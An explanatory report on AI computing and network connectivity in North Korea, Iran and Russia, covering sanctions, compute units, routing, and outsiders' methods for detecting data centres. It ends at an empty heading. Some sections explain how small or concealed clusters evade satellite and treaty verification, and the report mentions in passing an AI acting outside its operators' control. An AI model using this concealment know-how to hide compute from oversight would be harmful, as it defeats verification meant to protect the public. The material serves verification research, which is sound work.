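# AI compute and connectivity in sanctioned states: North Korea, Iran and Russia

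## Which states are under sanctions, and how is AI compute measured?

North Korea, Iran and Russia are under broad sanctions, which restrict trade, finance and technology dealings with a state, or with named people and firms, to change that state's conduct. Export controls are narrower rules that require sellers to get a licence before shipping particular goods. Together, sanctions and export controls bar all three countries from buying the advanced chips that large AI models run on. Each country still has some computing of its own and some connection to the global internet. The subject has drawn attention in AI governance because a state beyond the reach of foreign courts and regulators might host a dangerous AI system, one that could cause large-scale harm through misuse or by acting outside its operators' control.

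### What restricts sales to each country

North Korea is formally under the widest ban of the three states. The UN Security Council has sanctioned it since 2006 over its nuclear weapons and missiles, and the Council's decisions bind every UN member. The most relevant provision for computing is paragraph 7 of the Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017), which requires all states to prohibit the supply, sale or transfer to North Korea of goods under codes 84 and 85 of the international customs nomenclature. Code 84 includes computers and servers, and code 85 includes integrated circuits. The only exception is for spare parts for civilian airliners. The ban applies wherever the goods were made, so a Chinese trader who sends a Taiwanese server across the border breaches the resolution. Because the text uses the term "industrial machinery", a government could argue that the ban doesn't cover office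 computers. NK News interpreted the ban broadly in *Resolution 2397 bans N. Korea from buying all machinery, electronics, vehicles*. The resolution also gave states 24 months to send home North Koreans earning money on their territory, which affects the country's IT workers abroad.

Each government enforces these measures at its own border, and until 2024 a UN Panel of Experts investigated and reported on how well they did so. Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024) records that Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on 28 March 2024, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, and that the mandate expired on 30 April. According to the UN meeting record, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, the Russian delegate complained that the panel printed biased information and analysed newspaper headlines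 and poor photographs. The American delegate said Russia vetoed the renewal because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations over the previous year. The timing supports the American account, but it does not answer the Russian complaint about the quality of the panel's work.

The sanctions remain in force. A group of governments that includes France, Germany, Britain and the United States has since set up its own monitoring team outside the UN. Third countries give its reports less weight than they gave the panel's, because Russia and China take no part in them. The gap in the regime is at the Chinese border. China voted for Resolution 2397, but no neutral body now reports on whether Chinese customs officers apply it.

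The main sanctions on Iran are American. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026) describes them as arguably the most extensive US sanctions on any country. They ban nearly all US trade with Iran and include secondary sanctions, under which foreign banks and companies risk penalties for dealing with Iranian targets. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, states in *Iran export controls* that anyone exporting most items on the US control list to Iran, or re-exporting them there from a third country, needs a licence.

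US law also covers goods that never pass through the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad counts as American for licensing purposes if its maker used certain US technology or software, or a plant that depends on them. Since nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools or design software, such a rule can cover chips from almost anywhere. The Bureau widened the Iran rule in July 2024, in its *Iran Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2024), after Congress ordered it to.

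Countries disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted them but included a "snapback" mechanism. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains that if a party to the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance", the old sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council votes to keep them off. A permanent member cannot block their return with a veto, because they return if the Council does nothing. France, Germany and Britain gave notice in August 2025. A draft resolution to extend the relief got only four votes, and the three governments and the United States hold that the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025.

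Russia and China reject this. According to Security Council Report (2025), they and Iran argued that the three European countries had lost the right to invoke the mechanism because they had aligned themselves with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, kept some national sanctions, and skipped the remedies that the deal required them to try first. Russia and China also argue that the Council resolution behind the deal expired as scheduled on 18 October 2025, and that the sanctions ended with it. Western states reply that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

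Russia and China have been able to stop UN monitoring of the Iran sanctions. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension for the expert panel, whose members the Council had never managed to appoint. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the two countries had rejected eight candidates and that the sanctions committee still had no chair. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) summarises the UN measures as freezing Iranian assets abroad, halting arms deals and penalising missile work. The legal dispute therefore has limited bearing on AI hardware, since the measures would probably not cover an ordinary server for a civilian buyer even if everyone agreed that they were in force.

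The gap for Iran is again trade with China, which does not accept the snapback and has been the main buyer of Iranian oil. After a June 2026 memorandum with Iran collapsed in renewed fighting in July, the United States began a campaign named Operation Economic Outcast to close this gap. According to UNN's *Iran's economy has been destroyed, and the regime is isolated*, the US Treasury claimed in December that 100 days of the campaign had halted Iran's oil trade, though the United States is a party to the conflict and was judging its own success.

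Russia has a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council, and no UN measure restricts trade with it. A coalition led by the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan imposed the controls after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The coalition includes Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips and memory, but not China. Its leading members keep a common list of 50 types of high-priority goods. Integrated circuits are in the top tier because Russia makes few of its own and there are few manufacturers worldwide.

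The best public measure of the effect is *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), published by the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre. It finds that the value of Russia's imports of the listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period, and that China now supplies about 75% of the trade that partner countries report. Before the war, integrated circuits came mostly from the Netherlands. That trade ran at about $20 million a month in 2021, then rose to $63 million in December of that year, which looks like stockpiling. Hong Kong has since become the largest source, at a much lower level than the Dutch trade, and some of what it ships is probably Western product resold at a markup.

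One can conclude from these figures that Russia's supply of chips is tighter and more expensive than before 2022, but not how many AI chips arrived. Russia no longer publishes its customs data, so Risinger and colleagues relied on what its trading partners report, which they say undercounts evasion. The United Arab Emirates, a known evasion route, reports no product-level data. The top tier also combines accelerators with memory and cheap controllers.

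Threats against third countries can reduce their exports to sanctioned states. Indian exports of another group of listed electronics to Russia rose from a monthly average of at most $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September, after the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks. China's share has stayed roughly the same.

Separate US rules cover advanced AI chips, and their main target is China. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if its computing rate passed a threshold and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded by making versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed test and extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries. For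 Iran and North Korea, the chip rules added little because existing bans already covered nearly everything. The rules still matter because they govern how many advanced chips are legally in China and other countries from which they could be diverted, meaning moved to a forbidden buyer through a permitted one.

The chip rules do not cover slower chips that fall below the threshold, or customers who rent time on a machine abroad, since they import no hardware. China also makes its own AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line. The US government maintains that these may also fall under its foreign direct product rules, but it has no practical way to inspect a sale between a Chinese vendor and a Russian buyer.

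### The units of AI compute

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Huawei Ascend. Its computing rate is the number of multiplications and additions it can do in a second. Nvidia rates its A100, introduced in 2020, at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the main server version of the H100, from 2022, at about 989 trillion. (Nvidia's data sheets also list a figure twice as high, which applies only when half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern.) Analysts measure a mixed stock of accelerators in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total computing rate. A thousand A100s, for example, make about 320 H100-equivalents.

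The unit overstates the capability of some stocks of chips because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which limit what a cluster can do. Three hundred chips spread over thirty universities count the same as three hundred in one hall, but only those in the hall could readily work together on one large model.

How much this matters depends on the task. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model. A common approximation puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of the model's parameters (the numerical values that it learns) times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

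6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A thousand H100s working at 40% of their rated speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster, would take about 184 days to train the model. Running the trained model takes far less hardware. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, it fills 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold the model and leave 20 gigabytes for the computation.

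A country without the thousand chips for training can instead use an open-weight model that someone else has trained. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of such a model, and controls on hardware don't prevent the download.

Electric power gives outsiders a way to cap their estimates. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia's standard server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 for each chip, and cooling and electrical losses bring the total to roughly 1.5 kilowatts. For a site with a supply of 10 megawatts:

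10,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW per H100 ≈ 6,700 H100s

This is an upper bound, and the true figure is usually far lower. Most data centers spend their power on ordinary servers and storage, and an announced capacity may describe a plan or a grid connection rather than equipment in use. The chip model also matters. The same site could power 10,000 A100s, at about 1 kilowatt each all told, which would equal about 3,200 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, does more work per watt, and 10 megawatts of them would equal roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The bound of 6,700 therefore depends on the assumption that the site's AI chips are all H100s or older Nvidia models.

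### How networks connect

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks called autonomous systems. Each has its own number and announces its addresses to other networks. Autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can reach. Few connect directly to more than a handful of others, so most buy transit, a service in which another network carries their traffic to the rest of the internet.

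Suppose a data center has the number 64500 and a block of 256 addresses. It buys transit from the national telephone company, number 64501, which buys transit from a foreign carrier, number 64502. The data center's router announces the block to the telephone company's router, which adds the company's number and passes the announcement to the carrier. The carrier adds its own number and passes the announcement to the networks beyond it. A user in Brazil can then reach the data center through the path 64502, 64501, 64500.

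If the foreign carrier ends the contract and its routers discard the announcement, people inside the country can still use the machines in the data center. The user in Brazil loses access unless the telephone company also buys transit from a second carrier abroad, in which case routers elsewhere switch to that path, usually within minutes.

The number of independent links across a border is a good indication of a country's reachability, which is how far outsiders can locate, contact, disconnect or disable infrastructure there. Research projects collect and publish BGP announcements from around the world, so even a secretive state's links are partly visible. These announcements show which operators will carry traffic to a block of addresses, but they don't reliably indicate which building the machines are in or what they are computing.

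## How can outsiders tell what computing a closed state has?

Most public estimates of large data centers begin with a satellite image, because a government can keep the computers out of sight but the cooling equipment is hard to hide. A data center turns almost all of its electricity into heat, which it usually releases through equipment on the roof or beside the building. For smaller sites, researchers use network data and paperwork instead.

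### Satellite images

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, has published the most detailed method. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The first is cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top. The second is a row of backup generators, usually diesel, along the building. The third is a substation, which brings in power from the grid. In the United States, the substation is normally an open slab with boxes and cables on it, but in China it is often indoors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, operators in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put substations indoors, so an analyst looking at Iran can't count on seeing one.

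Images are good for checking claims about a known site. On 21 April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna reported that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from 3 April that showed unfinished foundations, and judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

A site that nobody has mentioned is much harder to find. Epoch AI usually starts from a news story, a company statement or a rumour. For example, it read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, found a group of buildings there, and confirmed they were Amazon's because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Even with American permit databases, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had covered only 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Closed states offer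 fewer leads of this kind.

### From fans to a ceiling on chips

Epoch AI's worked example is one building at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image from above shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI has a statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that converts the type, number and size of the units into a cooling capacity. For this building the model gives 210.5 megawatts. A permit document allows a check, because it states the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

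144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The match is close, but an analyst who misidentifies the equipment can get the wrong answer. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Even when the analyst identifies the equipment correctly, product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

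The next step is to find the power of the computing equipment alone, known as IT power. Power supplies and lighting also give off heat, so Epoch AI divides the cooling capacity by an overhead. This lies somewhere between 1 and the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power, which Epoch AI sets by default at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. With an overhead of 1.1 for the Omaha building:

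210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW

Any other value between 1 and 1.2 would change this result by a tenth at most.

The last step is to convert power into chips. Suppose that the same building stood in Russia and held only Nvidia H100s. Each chip's share of its server draws about 1.275 kilowatts, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes about 1.45 kilowatts:

191,000 kW ÷ 1.45 kW per H100 ≈ 132,000 H100s

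Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That margin gives a range here of about 94,000 to 184,000 chips. The error is probably larger in a sanctioned state, because Epoch AI tuned its model on the same reference sites it used to measure the error, and most of the data centers it studied are American. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ranged from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

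Uncertainty about the type of chip adds further error. Epoch AI usually infers the type from records of which company bought which chips, and no such records exist for smuggled hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 191 megawatts would support only 91,000 H100-equivalents. This figure is an upper limit, like the earlier bound for a 10-megawatt site. Epoch AI's overheads would reduce that earlier bound from 6,700 H100s to about 4,900.

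The Horinger estimate also shows what the method can reveal in a less open country. Epoch AI dated the start of land clearing to October 2023 and tracked each building through a series of images. It took parked cars and coloured smears over the fans, which appear when the blades are moving, as signs that a building was operating. In March 2026 it saw water vapour above some of the towers on one building but none above another building, which still had a crane over it. It also used sources that a more secretive state might not supply, including a local government notice about the completion of one building and a reported figure of about 76% of racks in use.

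### Thermal images

An ordinary image shows that cooling equipment exists, and a thermal image can show whether it is running. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a report by SynMax, which sells such monitoring, describes a 50-megawatt building in Vineland, New Jersey, with a reported start date of October 2025. In March 2026, drone images showed the rooftop cooling fully installed, but thermal images indicated that the building was not operating. An estimate based only on the cooling equipment would have credited the building with tens of thousands of chips.

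Satellites can measure the heat of buildings in closed states, though in less detail than a drone could. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of 3.5 metres, in March 2026, and UP42's *SatVu* page offers its images for sale to the public. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay in a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips inside run constantly. Cryptocurrency mines also run constantly. The site SatVu (2025) used to advertise its images was a Bitcoin mine in Texas, and Iran and Russia both have many mines. A warm roof shows that a building is using power, but analysts need other evidence to tell what the power is for.

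### Routing tables, latency and address scans

Routing data can show to the second when a country's connections change. CircleID's *Russia Appears to Have Begun Providing an Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017) reports that Doug Madory, an analyst at the network company Dyn, and Martyn Williams, a North Korea specialist, saw North Korea's only internet provider gain a path through the Russian carrier TransTelecom at 09:07:51 UTC on 1 October 2017.

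Latency, the time a reply takes to come back, limits how far away a machine can be. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fiber in a millisecond, so a machine with a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several cities can show that a server registered in Tehran is actually in Frankfurt. A slow reply doesn't prove that a machine is far away, because the traffic may have taken an indirect route.

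In an address scan, a researcher sends a connection request to every address in a block and records which ones reply. The replies often identify the software and sometimes the equipment. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2018) combined routing tables, address locations and third-party data to study how North Korea's leaders used the internet between March and August 2018. It found that they had a full range of old and cutting-edge devices.

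None of these methods can find a machine that has no public address. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the building. An operator can also disconnect the cluster from outside networks altogether.

### Reconstructing North Korea's fiber network

Outsiders have had to study North Korea's domestic network almost entirely through indirect evidence. Most users can't reach the internet from it, so scans from abroad reveal little about it. *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026), by 38 North, a group that analyses the country, describes the network using satellite images, state media, escapees' accounts and other data.

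North Korea's state news agency reported in September 1995 that workers had completed an optical fiber telephone project. The United Nations Development Programme had helped install this backbone, which the state later extended to cities across the country. State television has since shown a rural cell tower near Pyongyang, and commercial satellite images from 2026 show a base station near Haeju, a provincial capital, and a television relay station in the remote county of Kim Hyong Jik. From images like these, 38 North concludes that mobile coverage extends over much of the country. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts coverage at 94% of the population. The union's figure of 1.18 million fixed lines is less convincing, because it has not changed since the mid-2000s.

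The evidence is strongest at the Russian border, where two independent sources agree. A map on TransTelecom's website showed a line running up to North Korea, and routing data then recorded when traffic could start to use it. The evidence is vaguer inside the country. 38 North writes that the network "appears to connect to most government offices", official organisations and educational institutions in towns and cities, and that rural connections are unclear. It doesn't trace the cable between towns. The towers don't show the route either, since a tower may pass its traffic on by microwave radio instead of fiber.

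A computing center in a provincial town could probably provide AI services to offices across North Korea without using the internet, and someone watching BGP announcements from abroad would see no sign of it.

### Trade records, tenders, papers and rankings

Paper records can identify chips that images do not show. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI dataset that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. A diverted shipment of a thousand chips would be about 0.02% of the 4.5 million, far too small to show up as a discrepancy.

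Customs data can reveal a shipment of computing hardware if someone declared it honestly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes using these data to track key components for large computing facilities. Data centers need many specialised parts besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes checking the records of the companies that supply them too. Both kinds of record are harder to use for the sanctioned states because smugglers lie about the product or the buyer.

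A procurement tender often lists the chip model and quantity, and sometimes the building. It shows what a public body intended to buy, but the seller may have delivered something else or nothing. Secret buyers don't publish tenders. Academic papers are better evidence of use, because machine-learning researchers often state which chips they trained on. A paper that mentions eight A100s suggests that its authors had access to at least eight, although they may have rented them abroad. Adding up the chips reported in different papers can count the same server several times.

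Supercomputer rankings include only machines that their owners choose to publicize. Owners submit their own results to the best-known ranking, the TOP500, using a test of high-precision linear algebra, which differs from AI work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to compile a list of over 500 AI machines worldwide. This search was broader than the TOP500 alone, but it would still miss any cluster about which nobody has published anything.

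### The size below which detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the physical signs of a data center weaken as it gets smaller. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which is lower than Epoch AI's figure.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | How unusual it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | Rare on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
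| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

They also cite a test of an automatic classifier for satellite images. The classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a small sample, and the two authors acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 rests on a single analysis. A skilled analyst with a tip about the location could surely do better than the classifier. The physical argument is stronger than the test, because a small site uses the same cooling equipment as its neighbours.

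A cluster of 16 H100s is well below the smallest size in the table. Its two servers draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten electric kettles, and fit in one rack in an office building. It could run eight copies of the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier. One proposed treaty on advanced AI would require monitoring of clusters with 16 or more H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than what satellites can reliably find. If analysts search satellite images of a country and find no data center, they have some evidence against a large training site there but almost none against a cluster of 16 H100s.

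These thresholds assume that nobody is trying to hide computing sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if someone is, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or a disguised factory. Large training runs need frequent repairs. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Sixteen chips would be much easier to hide. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) notes that chips could be "hidden in plain sight" in a declared server room.

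### What intelligence services may know

Intelligence services can use sources that researchers can't, such as informants and intercepted messages. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that they could also trace payments for chip rentals, interview researchers and run sting operations against people willing to sell to a covert project. These methods don't depend on the size of the building, so one engineer or broker could reveal a single rack that satellites would miss.

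How much intelligence services have found is unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the "hope that the U.S. secretly maintains a credible estimate" for China, which is a far larger target. The services may not see everything. In 2010 South Korea's unification minister admitted that fiber-optic cables supplied by the South had made it harder to spy on the North, according to a newspaper story reproduced by North Korean Economy Watch. A fiber normally has to be tapped somewhere along its length, while radio signals can be picked up at a distance. Similarly, sensors that detect vibration from underground machinery work only if someone has placed them near the suspected site.

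Western intelligence services have a mixed record of detecting secret weapons programmes. They penetrated the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology, but they also reported that Iraq had weapons it did not have. When a government publishes a figure for a rival's computing, outsiders can rarely see the evidence behind it, and articles that repeat the figure are not independent evidence.

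## What AI computing does Russia have?

Russia probably has between 5,000 and 20,000 H100-equivalents of AI computing, almost all of it on foreign chips. The lower figure comes from the Russian IT group T1, whose March 2026 count is the most detailed public one. The upper figure is a rough estimate based on what Russian buyers spend on AI servers. Even 20,000 would be about a quarter of the 81,000 that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

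### T1's count

T1 estimated that commercial data centers in Russia used over 10,000 GPUs, expressed as Nvidia A100s, and that companies had about 8,000 more on their own premises, according to CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация*. At the computing rates given earlier for the two chips, the total in H100-equivalents is:

18,000 × 312 ÷ 989 ≈ 5,700

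T1 estimated the number of chips from the digital technology spending that more than 260,000 companies reported to Rosstat, the state statistics agency, along with public data such as an index of each industry's readiness for AI. Converting rubles into chips requires assumptions about prices and about the share of spending that goes to accelerators, and an error in either would change the total.

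The method probably misses some chips. Military and intelligence agencies are unlikely to report their purchases to Rosstat, and a company that bought smuggled hardware has a reason to describe it vaguely. It is unclear whether "company premises" includes the supercomputers that the largest technology firms run for their own use.

T1 rents out computing power, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. When presenting the study, its deputy head, Kirill Bulgakov, argued that demand was growing for services that let customers expand without buying equipment. The finding that only 9% of Russian organisations have all the AI computing they need helps sell such services. The chip count matters less to T1's sales, so there is less reason to suspect T1 of slanting it.

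A year earlier, Dariy Khalitov, a vice president of the telecoms company Rostelecom, gave a similar figure. He said that Russian data centers had about 10,000 GPUs and would need 70,000 by 2030, according to www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025). This is weak confirmation because Khalitov was counting chips of any model, and both companies rent out computing and may have relied on the same industry estimates.

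The other figure in circulation is around 9,000 GPUs, and it covers only Sberbank (Sber), the state-owned bank that leads Russia's AI development. It comes from *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025), an article for the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. An anonymous expert with close ties to Sber's AI team told Dobrynin that the bank had accumulated that many since February 2022, but RFE/RL could not confirm it.

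The expert did not name the chip model. If the chips were all H100s, Sber would own over one and a half times as much computing as T1 found in the whole country. If they were A100s, they would equal about 2,800 H100s, or half of T1's total. The expert's figure and T1's could both be right if Sber bought mostly A100s or weaker chips, but T1 may also have missed some of the bank's chips.

### What the spending figures suggest

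Russian buyers spend more on AI servers than one would expect from T1's count. Alexander Bakulin of the server maker Yadro said customers bought about 60 billion rubles' worth in 2025, while its rival Fplus put the market at 30 to 40 billion, according to CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов*. The independent analyst Alexei Boiko thought Bakulin's figure "excessively bold". In MForum.ru's *Рынок серверов ИИ в России оценили в 60 млрд* (2026), he wrote that the true figure could be half as large and that no public data could settle the matter.

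Take the lowest of these figures, 30 billion rubles, which is about $375 million at 80 rubles to the dollar. Suppose that buyers paid $50,000 for each H100 with its share of the server, somewhat more than the usual price elsewhere:

$375 million ÷ $50,000 = 7,500 H100s

On these assumptions, Bakulin's 60 billion rubles would have bought 15,000 H100s in one year, which is more AI computing than T1 found in the entire country. Adding these to an older stock of about 5,000 gives the upper estimate of 20,000.

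The real number is probably lower. Middlemen may charge far more than $50,000, and some machines sold as AI servers contain cheaper cards. The Wall Street Journal analysed UN trade data and found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war (*Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, reprinted in To Vima). Trade data miss goods that smugglers mislabel, but a fall of that size is hard to reconcile with purchases of 15,000 H100s the following year.

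Other market totals range from 8 billion to over 112 billion rubles, mainly because they measure different things. The rental and on-premises figures below come from ServerNews' *Расходы на аренду GPU-серверов в России достигли 17 млрд руб*, and the cloud services figures come from Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Дорогие GPU и новые риски* (2026).

| Estimate for 2025 (billion rubles) | What it covers | Who made it |
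|---|---|---|
| Over 112 | GPU systems for customers' own premises, bought or rented | MWS Cloud |
| 65.5 | All use of cloud services for AI | Apple Hills Digital |
| 63 | AI accelerators | T1 |
| 60 | New AI servers | Yadro |
| 30–40 | AI servers | Fplus |
| 17 | Rental of dedicated GPU servers | Reg.oblako |
| 8.2 | GPU servers in public clouds | Apple Hills Digital |

The totals can't be added together because a cloud company that buys a server and rents it out appears in the table at least twice. Most of the estimates come from companies that sell the products they are measuring.

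### Yandex's supercomputers

Russia's best-documented AI machines belong to Yandex, the country's largest technology company. Its three supercomputers were all built from A100s before the 2022 controls. The chip counts below come from Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026), except Galushkin's, which comes from volny.centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*. The rankings come from CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026).

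| Machine | A100s | H100-equivalents | Site until October 2026 | TOP500 rank, 2021 | TOP500 rank, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | 1,592 | 500 | Sasovo | 19 | 101 |
| Galushkin | 1,088 | 340 | Vladimir | 36 | 134 |
| Lyapunov | 1,096 | 350 | Sasovo | 40 | 161 |

Yandex's three supercomputers have 3,776 A100s in total, or about 1,200 H100-equivalents. According to a source quoted by Forbes, they are independent machines rather than one large cluster, so the largest system Yandex could readily use for a single training run is Chervonenkis, with about 500 H100-equivalents.

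Over 500 Yandex employees shared these machines, running more than 200,000 jobs a month, from training language models to improving search. Valery Stromov, who heads Yandex's voice assistant business, told Forbes that when traffic falls in the evening, an automatic system switches some servers from answering users' requests to training models.

The machines also show that a large cluster can stay out of public view for almost a year. Yandex put Lyapunov into operation in December 2020, but it did not enter the TOP500 until November 2021, when Vedomosti's *Россия поднялась на девятую строчку в мировом рейтинге суперкомпьютеров* (2021) described the three machines as previously unknown. With them, the number of Russian machines on the list rose from three to seven in a year.

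The present condition of the three supercomputers is disputed. Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's data centers in Sasovo on 8 October 2026, in Kaluga on 9 October and in Vladimir on 11 October. *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (UA.News, 2026) reports that an investigation by T-invariant, an independent Russian-language science publication, concluded that all three were out of action indefinitely. The data centers cooled their servers with outside air, so soot from the fires got into the racks and caused short circuits. T-invariant estimated that cleaning could take up to six months and that replacing damaged A100s would take years.

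Yandex later said that none of the three machines was damaged and that it was setting them up at new sites, but it gave no date for a restart. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers and shareholders. Its claim is hardest to accept for Galushkin, because satellite images published by RFE/RL show damage to both data halls at Vladimir. However, T-invariant's account of the soot explains how the machines could have failed but doesn't show that they did. If all three are lost, Russia has about a fifth less computing power than T1's total, assuming T1 counted them.

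Two weeks after the first strike, Yandex's cloud customers still could not access some of their data. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026) reports that by 23 October engineers had restored access to 90.47% of customer data on Yandex Cloud, some of it at a site that opened that day. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* reports that Yandex has also blurred four of its data centers on its own online maps. The blurring hides little from analysts who can buy images of the sites elsewhere.

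### Sber, the universities and the Sprut server

T-invariant lists six supercomputers as Russia's largest, three of which belong to Yandex. According to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, the others are Sber's Christofari and Christofari Neo, at the Skolkovo technology park near Moscow, and GROM, which the telecoms company MTS runs in the nearby town of Lytkarino.

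Sber and its subsidiary SberCloud presented the Christofari supercomputer in 2019, and SberCloud used it to offer customers a machine-learning service. The more powerful Christofari Neo followed in 2021. SberCloud has since become Cloud.ru and no longer belongs to the bank. According to Vedomosti's *Сбербанк планирует создать третий суперкомпьютер за 500 млрд рублей*, Christofari ranked 125th and Christofari Neo 201st in the TOP500 in 2025. This order is probably a mistake, since Neo is the more powerful machine.

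Two university clusters, Lomonosov-2 at Moscow State University and cHARISMa at the Higher School of Economics, are not in the ranking. Fplus estimated that science and education accounted for only 10 to 15% of AI server purchases in 2025, compared with 50 to 60% for the public sector.

Russian companies assemble servers for this market, all with foreign GPUs. In December 2025 the manufacturer Delta Computers introduced the Delta Sprut XL, which it advertised as the country's most powerful AI platform. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that the server's data sheet lists support for up to 20 Nvidia H200s. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more memory, at 141 gigabytes. A full Sprut would therefore count as 20 H100-equivalents, and its 2.8 terabytes of GPU memory could hold a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each.

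Sokolov, a Ukrainian military analyst, treats the Sprut as evidence that Russia relies on smuggled chips. Delta's founder, Andrey Chernyshev, has more or less agreed, saying that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips". But the data sheet shows only that the machine can hold 20 H200s, not how many machines Delta has sold or how many H200s the buyers obtained.

### Sber's 500-billion-ruble plan and the Balakovo site

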